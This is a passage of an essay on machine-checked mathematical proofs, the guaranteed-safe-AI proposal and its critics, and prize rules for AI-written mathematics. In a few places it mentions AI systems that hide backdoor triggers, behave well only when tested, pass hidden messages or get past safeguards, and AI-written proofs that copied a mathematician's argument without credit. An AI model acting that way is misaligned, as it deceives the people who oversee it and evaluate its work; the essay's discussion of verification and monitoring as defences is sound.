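Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, recorded the first day's checks. All the files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC. The release contained five main theorems, including a generalisation of the hypothesis to a related family of functions, and all five used only Lean's three standard axioms. The proof's copy of mathlib matched the official one byte for byte, so nobody had tampered with the definition of the zeta function. By about 18:17 Lean's kernel had rechecked every compiled file and rejected none. A second checker, nanoda, accepted the full exported proof at 19:05, and a third, con-leche, accepted it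 at 21:19 after running for 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

Some runs gave no verdict at first. Five files hit the default step limit of another checker, lean4lean, and passed when Sutherland raised the limit. Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, could not check the proof because they did not support one construction in it. Neither outcome counted against the proof, but including them makes the record more convincing than one that lists only passes.

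To check that the code proved the right statement, volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. A changed definition would be easy to hide in 17 million lines of code, and this check meant that nobody had to search for one.

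At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, less than a day after Sutherland's last entry, the communities published a joint statement expressing "full confidence" in the proof. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed it. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and produced the same export file. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. This addresses the worry that Lean's own logic might have a flaw. The joint statement covers the classical hypothesis. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo that covered all five theorems and finished without errors the same day. Rubinstein published his scripts so that others could repeat the check.

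The verification did not depend on Alpöge's reputation or Anthropic's. The final checks ran on what the communities call an inert export, a file of pure proof data that cannot execute anything. They took this precaution in case the original code was malicious, though they had no particular reason to suspect it. It let them reach a firm verdict on a huge file, written with an AI, without assuming the file was safe.

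On the same day, according to Torres, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in it. The draft was less than a two-hundredth as long as Alpöge's written versions, but nothing settled whether it was correct the way the next day's verdict did for Alpöge's proof. Readers can report a gap, the author can try to repair it, and the argument can go on for months. The comparison is a little unfair, since Masullo's draft may be wrong and Alpöge's proof was right. But Lean would have rejected a wrong proof just as quickly, and its author could have found out before posting it.

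An expert's job changes when the checker is the judge. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, completing a 20-year-old list of 100 theorems for proof assistants. Anthropic asked Buzzard, who had been formalising a different proof of the theorem, to look at the 13 million lines of code. He put them in a sandbox, tried to compile them and ran out of memory. He told the company that he couldn't make any claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland says the Riemann proof requires about 100 gigabytes of memory, which is more than most people own but easy to rent.

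Checking was fast in November largely because the statement was short. Xena describes two harder cases. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions because mathlib lacked the concepts. The company Axiom announced a proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully. He thinks that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's code proves it. That is reasonable, since a wrong list of groups would probably make the theorem false and impossible to prove, but it is weaker evidence than there was for the zeta function. If the Riemann hypothesis had needed 5,600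 lines of unfamiliar definitions, people would have needed much longer to check them, even though the software could still have finished in a day.

### OpenAI's October manuscripts

A month earlier, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI had made a larger and messier release of 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI promised more formalisations later and warned in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

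OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Buzzard's post on Xena confirms that none of the three had a Lean proof.

The three withdrawals fit the case for machine checking well, because a kernel would reject an argument broken by a sign error. But three is a small sample, and OpenAI did not choose at random which papers to formalise, so the ones with Lean code may have been more straightforward to begin with.

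The release also shows that a paper can come with Lean code that doesn't cover its main result. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counted around 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main result. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never said otherwise, and Buzzard thought the company had probably published while some formalisations were incomplete. He also saw no reason to expect the other papers to fail his tests, although nobody had yet run those tests on many of them.

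A prize contest avoids this confusion because the organiser writes the statement. Under the Grand Challenge's rules, a contestant who returned a proof of Corollary 5.4 would have got no points. The OpenAI papers had no such organiser, and for many of them readers had to work out what the code proved.

### Applying the argument to AI systems

Some researchers want to judge AI systems by proof as well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. The *safety specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification, relative to the world model.

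Suppose an AI controls a pump that fills a 100-litre tank. In the world model, the water rises by at most 6 litres in any minute when the pump is on and never rises when it is off. The specification requires that the level never exceed 100 litres. The AI decides once a minute whether to run the pump, and it always leaves the pump off when the level is above 94 litres. If the level is 94 or less, one more minute of pumping brings it to at most 100. If the level is higher, the pump stays off and the level can't rise. So if the tank starts at 100 litres or less, it never overflows. Lean could check this argument easily. The argument doesn't depend on how the AI decides what to do at 94 litres or below, so that part could be a neural network that nobody understands.

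Testing could not establish the same thing, because an engineer could watch the tank for a year and still not know what would happen in the second year. Dalrymple and colleagues make this argument about AI systems in general. They point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that testers have no practical way to find, and a system might recognise that it is being tested and behave well only then. A proof that covers every input leaves no such gap, because it holds whether or not an input looks like a test.

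They also compare AI with civil engineering. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the failure rate later fell below 0.4% per decade as engineers came to understand the theory. They want developers of dangerous AI systems to carry a similar burden of proof. The strongest guarantee they describe is a full formal proof, but they also allow an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Where nobody can find a proof or formally define the desired behaviour, they allow an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Lean can check a proved bound in the usual way, but an estimate would lose much of the finality that makes machine judging attractive.

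Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who are among the paper's 17 authors, had argued for provably safe systems in a 2023 paper. Their argument builds on the difference between finding a proof and checking one. People may never be able to understand a very capable AI or be sure of its motives. But they can ask it to build a system and prove that the system meets their requirements, then check the proof with a simple checker they trust. They use the system only if the proof passes, and can then rely on it without having to trust the AI that built it.

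The argument needs at least five premises:

1. A sound checker's verdict doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof.
2. AI systems can find and formalise very long proofs.
3. Somebody can describe the AI system itself precisely enough to prove things about it.
4. The world model covers every effect of the system that matters for safety.
5. The specification rules out what people want it to rule out.

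The first two premises come from mathematics, and the evidence for them is now very good. The communities treated the Riemann proof as potentially hostile code and still reached full confidence in it, although people found bugs in Lean's kernel that same year. The second premise was a forecast when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. Now that two Lean proofs of more than 10 million lines each have appeared within three months, it is hard to argue that safety proofs, if they exist, would be too long for AI systems to write.

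The third premise goes beyond pure mathematics, but software engineers have some experience with it. Leonardo de Moura gave several examples in a May 2026 talk, *Lean: Machine-Checked Proofs as Infrastructure for AI and Science*. At Google, Jonathan Protzenko proved that a piece of image-processing code never reads outside the bounds of a list. Amazon keeps a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access rules, and compares it with the production code on about 100 million random tests every night. These are useful guarantees about code that people wrote to be read. Proving something about the behaviour of a large neural network, which consists of billions of learned numbers, is a different kind of task. In the tank example, engineers could avoid that task by adding a simple switch that cuts the power above 94 litres and proving things about the switch.

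The fourth premise is new, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis needs no model of the physical world. The tank proof does need one, and if the pump can deliver 8 litres a minute, the tank may overflow even though the proof is flawless. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to include all potential future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. An engineer who measured 6 litres a minute might write 10 into the model and have the AI stop the pump at 90 litres instead. It is much less clear how to add a safety margin to a model of how people will respond to an AI's advice.

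The fifth premise has a counterpart in mathematics, since the statement of the Riemann hypothesis also had to be right. But number theorists already agreed on what the hypothesis meant before anyone put it into Lean. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI must never take an action that may plausibly cause harm to a human. Specifying this rule requires formal definitions of both "harm" and "cause". They acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general, though theoretical proposals exist, and critics see this difficulty as the plan's weakest point. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using several specifications at once, or having a system learn a range of them. Ideally, they would have society deliberate collectively on how much risk to accept.

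## The case that the difficulty lies in the specification

Critics of provably safe AI accept that Lean could check a safety proof as reliably as it checks mathematical proofs, but they doubt that the proof would be about the right thing. A safety proof shows that a formal description of a system satisfies a formal specification. Someone has to write the description by observing a real machine in its setting, and the specification by asking what people want. No proof can confirm that the description is accurate, because the machine is a physical object rather than a formula, or that the specification captures what people want.

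### Moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The people who met to assess the threat didn't believe it, because international tension was fairly low, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The station had detected radar signals reflected by the rising moon, which the system's designers had not predicted.

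In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith addressed a congress of physicians campaigning against nuclear war. The United States was planning a missile defence system that would need an estimated 10 million lines of code. Smith asked whether people could sleep more easily if somebody proved all such programs correct, and he answered no. Researchers at the time could verify only programs of up to several hundred lines, but he didn't base his argument on that limit. This was wise, because AI systems have since written Lean proofs of more than 10 million lines.

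Smith's main point was that programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of the same simplified model of part of the world. The model used at Thule left out the moon. The specification would have left it out too, so Smith saw no reason to think that proving the program met its specification would have exposed the problem. Simulations have the same weakness, because engineers build them from the same model. He wanted computer scientists to call proofs that a program meets its specification "relative consistency" rather than "correctness".

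A specification can also go wrong when the subject is simple arithmetic. Smith imagines a program that splits a number C into two factors, with the specification that A × B = C. Here is a Lean version, along with a proof:

```lean
theorem factor (C : ℤ) : ∃ A B : ℤ, A * B = C :=
  ⟨1, C, by ring⟩
```

Given 14, a program based on this proof returns 1 and 14. The programmer wanted 2 and 7, so they add the condition that neither factor may be 1. A program that returns −1 and −14 meets the new specification. Requiring both factors to be greater than 1 rules this out, but then no program can meet the specification when C is 7. The programmer can find each mistake by trying an example, because they already know what a sensible factorisation looks like.

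For everyday objects it is harder to know when the list of conditions is complete. Smith tries to specify a refrigerator in a supplier contract by requiring an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, power use of at most 200 watts, half a cubic metre of space, and a manufacturing cost under $100. A cold plastic bag might qualify, as might a machine that fires projectiles when someone opens the door. The specification also rejects good refrigerators, since a customer can break the temperature rule by putting a toaster inside or unplugging the refrigerator. People reading a contract fill these gaps with common sense, which a proof checker lacks.

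### Fetzer's stronger claim

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that deduction can establish what an algorithm does, because an algorithm is a logical structure, but that a program running on a computer is a physical process, which people can learn about only from experience. He concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

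In *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, Ardis, Basili and eight colleagues (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that Tony Hoare, one of the field's founders, had aimed at exactly that. Hoare had written that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be found from its text by pure deduction.

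The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quoted this passage while trying to calm the dispute. A reader then pointed out that he had left out the words "in any given environment" from Hoare's statement about running a program. Smith had located the trouble in the environment. Barwise answered that the word was ambiguous, since it could mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

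Barwise thought that both sides tended to confuse a model with the thing it represents. He saw program verification as ordinary applied mathematics and considered the available models of computers better than most. However, he distinguished the correctness of a program from the correctness of a whole computer system, which also depends on the surroundings and the user. He wrote that modelling the user would be much harder than modelling the solar system, because a good model might have to include her beliefs about the program, what she wants from it and how well she can handle a mouse.

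Fetzer's argument is too broad. Lean's kernel is itself a program on a physical computer, so the argument applies equally to the verification of the Riemann hypothesis. Volunteers reduced that doubt by running several checkers on many machines, and the remaining doubt is too small to stop anyone awarding a prize. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, says the argument only works against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. He notes that the developers of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, still test whether its interface is what they intended.

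Smith's argument is harder to dismiss. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replied that some systems provably meet their requirements, and that the interesting question is which ones. His example was a chip that does pure arithmetic, assuming the hardware works as specified. For a system with a human operator, he recommended a conditional guarantee: if the operator follows the rules, the system behaves as required. Smith had anticipated this. He feared that designers who specify a system relative to its operators would end up proving that it raises a certain line by 3 volts, when people want it to launch a missile only if the attack is real.

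### The current critics

Zac Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, applies this objection to guaranteed safe AI. He maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, and says he quite likes formal verification. He argues that the framework's advocates "haven't actually solved the problem" but have moved it, because they now have to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, listing the dangers that worry them and asking why each one would or wouldn't be a problem.

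A list of threats can omit the moon as easily as a world model can, but the list takes less work to write, and people are unlikely to mistake it for a proof.

Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is a more detailed attack. It disputes, among other things, Tegmark and Omohundro's claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that physical, digital and social systems "can be precisely modeled as formal systems". Dickson asks for a real example of the kind of guarantee they describe. Companies already sell DNA synthesis machines and drones, and a proof that a machine could never make smallpox, or that a drone could never crash, would be worth a great deal of money. He argues that if such proofs were remotely practical, we should be able to think of several, but he knows of none for any engineered system.

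His strongest example is one where verification succeeded. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool covered errors in the software but not the landing as a whole. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

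The absence of examples is decent evidence about what was practical when Dickson wrote, but weaker evidence about the future, because verification used to take a lot of expensive human labour and AI systems can now do much of it. Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but doubted that it would help in time with modelling and specification. The mathematical results of 2026 don't settle whether he was right about modelling and specification.

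These critics make at least four different claims, which people often run together. In the case of the Thule station they would be:

- **The proof is too hard.** Nobody can prove that the program responds as specified to every possible radar signal.
- **The world model is wrong.** The proof succeeds, but the model has no moon.
- **Nobody can state the property.** No one can define "a real attack" in terms a computer can use.
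- **Nobody can validate the statement.** Someone writes a definition of "a real attack", and no one can tell whether it is right.

### If the proof is too hard

Hatfield-Dodds says even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what verification tools can usefully handle. Treating the model's arithmetic as exact doesn't help, because real hardware rounds numbers, so the conclusions would be about a different system.

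A common way to prove things about such calculations is to track the range in which each value must lie. Suppose x is between 0 and 1, and the program computes x − x. The simplest method treats the two inputs separately, so it gives a range from 0 − 1 = −1 to 1 − 0 = 1, although the true answer is always 0. In a large network, such overestimates can build up until the range includes every possible output and the bound is useless. Better methods account for both inputs being the same x, but the computation needed to track every such relationship grows very quickly with the size of the network.

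Steve Omohundro is enthusiastic about provable ranges in scientific computing, but he agrees that they are unlikely to work for the large networks behind current AI systems. Defenders of the framework reply that people need to verify only the plans or simple control programs that the network outputs with proofs, not the network itself. This answers the objection about size but leaves open whether such programs would be any good. Some critics expect systems restricted this way to be hopelessly uncompetitive.

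This is the least worrying of the four claims for a scored challenge. If the proof is too hard, nobody wins and the organisers keep their money. The Riemann hypothesis has been open for more than 160 years without leading anyone to a false conclusion. Organisers could also accept counterexamples, as SAIR does, in case the property is false.

### If the world model is wrong

Dickson's figures make detailed models of people look hopeless. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell with an unusually small set of genes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can take years to do harm. Google's scientists needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map about a millionth of a human brain.

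Omohundro replied under Dickson's post that physicists already have a complete formal theory of everything in ordinary life, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models and safety rules. Another commenter objected that nobody could predict from the fundamental theory alone how water freezes under pressure. The critics are right on this point, because a complete theory of particles doesn't give engineers a usable model of a chemical plant. They depend on approximations that they check by experiment.

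The better reply, which also justifies the safety margin in the tank example, is that a model can be rough as long as it errs on the side of caution. The framework's defenders say that to show a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no combination lets the virus in. This wouldn't require simulating a body. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, which the defenders accept. They also admit that the scheme is beyond current abilities.

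This answers Dickson's argument about trillions of cells, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson also mentions that somebody could use gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into a person's DNA. The virus model is very cautious about infection but doesn't cover gene editing, and making it more conservative wouldn't fix that omission.

Human adversaries make specification harder. Omohundro says that the accuracy a model needs depends on the strength of the adversary. An engineer's model of a steel beam may be accurate enough to account for wind and traffic but not for someone who tampers with the steel at the factory.

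The defenders' second response is to add a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicts and hands control to a simple backup system if the two diverge. In one version, the developers prove before each step that the backup could still rescue the system afterwards. They then need to look only a couple of steps ahead, and don't have to prove that the AI controller is always safe. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving a system for a limited period and shutting it down if nobody can verify it again.

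One critic answered that monitoring would be pointless if there were a guarantee. That seems unfair, because a guarantee that depends on an assumption is more useful when somebody is checking the assumption. But monitoring helps only if it detects a departure from the assumption before the damage is done and there is a safe fallback. An electrical grid may meet both conditions. Switching off a machine that has already released a pathogen does little to remedy the harm.

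A buyer also needs to know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Dickson points out that a buyer would have to inspect the wiring for defects and back doors, and that the user of an online chatbot can't inspect anything. The defenders suggest cryptographic seals that tie a proof to a particular system, but concede that people would still have to trust the hardware.

Organisers can score a challenge fairly even with a wrong model, because they can publish it as part of the problem so that every contestant works from the same one. But a pass then means only that the system is safe if the model holds. That qualification is small for software in a well-understood setting, but for anything that depends on how people behave, most of the uncertainty may be about whether the model holds.

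### If nobody can state the property

A commenter under Dickson's post gives a good example from software, which avoids the complications of biology. Designers can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once, or even that it always behaves exactly as they specified. Suppose they also want to prove that it never sends an innocent-looking series of requests that happens to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To state that requirement, they would need to describe every way the program's actions could damage every other system on the internet.

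The defenders reply that they specify conditions a particular system must never enter, such as an overload on a power line, rather than trying to define everything people care about. They see the best prospects in electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. Omohundro likewise describes his aim as protecting infrastructure, for example by proving that a device can't leak its cryptographic keys. Proving that a DNA synthesiser will refuse to make certain listed pathogens is a much more modest goal than proving that it will make nothing harmful.

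For questions with a single right answer, the defenders would limit a dangerous AI by requiring a proof that its answer is correct and a second proof that no other answer is. The AI could then only supply that answer or decline, so it could not choose among correct answers to pass on a hidden message or influence the reader. But most requests for advice, code or prose have many acceptable answers, and one critic asked what share of valuable work the method would cover.

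The narrower claims are sensible, and they leave room for many possible challenges. But in making them, the defenders concede the critics' main point about general-purpose AI. They say that formally specifying safety for a chatbot seems intractable, and that their approach doesn't suit chaotic systems or problems that depend on what individual people do. Organisers could not launch a prize for proving that an AI assistant will never manipulate its users, because they would have no formal statement to post.

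### If nobody can validate the statement

This is the most dangerous case for a prize because somebody can prove a subtly wrong statement and collect the money, leaving the public to believe that a system is safe when it isn't. Under the other three claims, either nobody wins or the result depends on an assumption that the organisers can print next to it.

Verification researchers have partial answers. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, argues that a specification should contain far fewer errors than an unverified program, because it is shorter and its author writes it in a language designed with safety in mind. The defenders of guaranteed safe AI add that a formal specification is at least explicit, so outsiders can read it and object. They also want AI systems to search for surprising consequences of a draft, which would help people notice what they left out. Such a search would have caught the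 factor of 1 in Smith's example.

These methods find mistakes that someone would recognise on sight. They are less useful where experts disagree about the right answer. A biology lab, for example, needs a rule that blocks dangerous experiments but still allows research into defences against the same dangers. If two biologists disagree about whether the rule should forbid a particular experiment, they are likely to disagree about a list of surprising cases too.

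Finally, the defenders reply that almost every approach to AI safety has a gap between what people write down and what they mean. That is true, and a fair answer to someone who wants to fund a different approach. It doesn't help the organiser of a contest, who has to settle the statement before anyone starts and pay whoever proves it. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark recommends having the AI do the work a kernel can check and leaving the specification to people.

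A bet about locks shows how quickly the problem appears. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in a post also called *Provably Safe AI*, listed projects that might demonstrate the approach, including a mechanical lock that nobody could pick. Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet against it. Under the terms he discussed with one of the framework's co-authors, he wins if no one has produced a formally verified design and at least three working copies by the end of 2026. Otherwise, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one of the locks.

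Another forum member asked what would count as picking, and whether it would include a robot arm that takes the key out of the owner's pocket. Someone else answered that any definition would have unanticipated loopholes, and that finding a good definition was a large part of the challenge. The two bettors agreed to let the team that runs the forum decide, rather than try to write a definition themselves.

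## The case for requiring human understanding

The best-known set of prizes in mathematics leaves the verdict to people, as the bettors on the unpickable lock did. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Lean's users expressed full confidence in Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis within about a day, but the institute takes much longer to reach a verdict.

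The Clay Mathematics Institute published its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) on 4 December, two weeks after Alpöge's announcement. The institute calls the discovery of a formally verified proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" and raises no doubt about the verification, but it expects that reaching "the required state of rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. It admits that it wrote its prize rules when formal verification was far less developed, but maintains that their underlying principles still hold because they concern "both correctness and the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It had expressed a similar hope for human understanding in September, after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement.

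This position makes sense given what the institute wanted from the prizes. It chose problems that would push mathematicians to develop new structures and methods, which it expected to be useful far beyond those problems. A Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody understood would show that the hypothesis is true, but mathematicians couldn't yet use whatever new ideas the proof contained.

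### The Clay rules

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* list three conditions that a solution must meet before the institute will consider it. It must appear in a "Qualifying Outlet", at least two years must pass after publication, and mathematicians around the world must generally accept it. Authors can't submit solutions to the institute directly.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), which the institute's board approved in 2018, describes how solutions are assessed. A solution must normally be published in a refereed journal of worldwide repute, though the institute can relax this if experts advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. To judge whether a solution has been accepted, the institute may consider how many independent articles, books and conferences discuss it, how good they are,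 and what awards the solution has won. It can then appoint a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, but the institute makes the final decision. The deliberations normally stay secret for 50 years, and the institute doesn't have to explain its decision to authors.

This is the opposite of the fixed, public rule Selsam wanted for the IMO Grand Challenge. The Clay rules also fit Alpöge's proof badly, because it is so long that a journal could hardly referee it in the usual way. Even if a journal published the proof before the end of 2026, the institute couldn't award the prize until the end of 2028.

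The rules require acceptance and never mention understanding. For most of the history of mathematics this distinction mattered little, because people had to follow a proof, or trust someone who had, before they could accept it. But people can accept the Riemann proof without understanding it. A proof that everyone accepts and nobody understands could still be the subject of many articles and conferences, and it would then qualify under a literal reading of the rules. The institute has sole discretion to decide what its rules mean, and the December statement suggests that it won't interpret them literally.

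Discretion also lets the institute handle a situation that a proof checker can't. If someone refutes one of the conjectures with an odd special case, and the problem remains open once mathematicians exclude that case, the institute can pay the finder a small award from other funds and keep the $1 million for the remaining problem. This provision doesn't cover Navier–Stokes or P versus NP, for which the institute evaluates proofs and disproofs in the same way.

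### Proof as a social process

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) gave the classic argument for this kind of caution in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*. They were attacking the formal verification of computer programs, whose advocates wanted programming to be more like mathematics. They replied that mathematicians don't come to believe theorems through formal logic. A mathematician tries an idea on a colleague at a blackboard, and drops or repairs it if the colleague isn't convinced. If the idea survives, it goes into a draft, then to referees, and then to readers who restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. Confidence grows as each of these people has a chance to find a mistake.

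Publication is an early stage in this process. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In 1945 *Time* magazine wrongly announced that Hans Rademacher had solved the Riemann hypothesis.

De Millo and colleagues thought that program verifications could never go through such a process, because they are long, shallow and so tedious that nobody would read them. People would have to believe them "blindly, as a pure act of faith, or not at all". The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* that the paper made excellent observations but drew some wrong conclusions about verification. He complained that it set a sensible engineering approach against a view held only by the most naive advocates of verification, though he conceded there were quite a few of them.

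The paper's forecasts were poor. It dismissed fully automatic verification as out of the question and predicted that a verifier would never pass a real-life program. It also overlooked a way to trust a proof without reading it. The volunteers who checked Alpöge's proof went through a social process too, but they examined the statement and the checkers rather than the argument. De Millo and colleagues quote the mathematician Yuri Manin, who said that a good proof "makes us wiser". The volunteers' checks gave them good reason to believe the theorem but didn't make them wiser in this sense.

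Commelin asked the IMO Grand Challenge's organisers why judges should trust a Lean solution and why it deserved a medal, though he thought the challenge was "awesome" and told them not to take his complaint too seriously. Judges can trust the solution because the kernel accepted it and they have read the formal statement. To justify the medal, they can say only that the solution is correct. That seems enough for an Olympiad, where human contestants also get full marks for a correct solution by ugly calculation. It is less satisfying in research, where mathematicians want to reuse the ideas.

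### First Proof

Experts can also give a verdict in days rather than years. In June 2026, AIMO went back to expert grading, and First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research mathematics, published the results of a contest that depended on expert graders.

First Proof's organisers had learned from an informal first round in February. Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, reported that experts began to question some solutions that looked credible almost as soon as the organisers released the answers. OpenAI thought six of its ten solutions were probably correct, but mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Nobody formally graded the entries, and it was hard to tell how much people had helped the AI systems.

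*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stricter second round. Between March and May, mathematicians contributed problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. They agreed not to discuss the problems with AI systems except under a no-data-retention arrangement, and not to work for AI companies during the project. One expert refereed each human solution. The organisers tried the problems on several leading models with a 30-minute limit and kept ten that none of the models solved.

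The organisers then ran four AI systems themselves, to rule out human help. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, and could write up to 12 pages per problem. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade the solutions. They didn't know which system had written which solution, and at least two of them reported on each solution. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A mistake counted as minor if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix it without anyone having to check the correction. The editors combined the reports into one verdict for each solution, which passed if it was judged essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

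| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one pass. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI mathematics, warns that this total combines all four systems and isn't a score for any one of them. The best system, ProofCouncil, passed six problems and returned nothing on a seventh because of server errors, though the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved that problem. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gave ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven".

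The referees mostly agreed. One referee called a solution to problem 1 "flawless", while another asked for "minor revisions". For problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject a solution or ask for major revisions, because it relied on a claim that was probably true but unproved. One referee placed a solution to problem 10 on the same borderline. None of these disagreements changed whether a solution passed. The referees worked in the same building and could ask each other to clarify the mathematics, which may have helped them agree. Expert graders in *GTBench* (2026), a test of AI on graduate-level graph theory, agreed less closely. Agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

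Human referees could also reward an answer that nobody had specified in advance. Problem 3 concerns a weighted average of independent 0-or-1 variables, each equal to 1 with probability p. It asks for which p the average is at least p with probability at least p. With three equal weights and p = 0.4, at least two of the variables must equal 1, which has probability 0.352, so the inequality fails. Mathematicians don't know the complete answer. The contributors had proved the inequality for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and ProofCouncil proved it for a different set of values, including a family that appeared to be new. All three referees passed ProofCouncil's answer. Lean could have checked the theorem, but somebody would still have had to decide whether it answered the question well enough.

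The referees also noticed that several solutions to problem 2 followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had set the problem, without properly crediting him. One copied his labels and, in places, his argument line by line, which a kernel would not detect.

Even expert grading does not fully test understanding. The organisers told referees to give the most weight to correctness, and to give any correct and comprehensible solution at least "minor revisions", however badly it was written. One solution to problem 6 was rated essentially flawless even though a referee found the "conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

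### Correctness and understanding as separate goods

The main reply to the Clay view is that correctness and understanding are both valuable, but a contest can judge them separately. In its third round, *Third Batch* (2026), First Proof gave separate scores for correctness, exposition and attribution. First Proof (2026) announced in October that ProofCouncil had solved nine of the ten problems correctly, but about a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations.

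If a proof can be known to be correct long before people understand it, delaying a verdict on correctness until they do withholds useful information. With a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, other mathematicians could safely build on the result while specialists spent years working out why it is true. A defender of the Clay rules could answer that fewer people will do that work once the prize has been awarded. But the rules have no provision for rewarding people who explain a solution afterwards, although they let the institute recognise earlier work that the solution depends on.

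Human grading is also slow. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's founders, told Moskowitz in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". Some correct solutions took hours to decipher. Thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. At that rate, OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts would take more than 1,100 expert days. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing, so reading a proof may now cost more than producing one.

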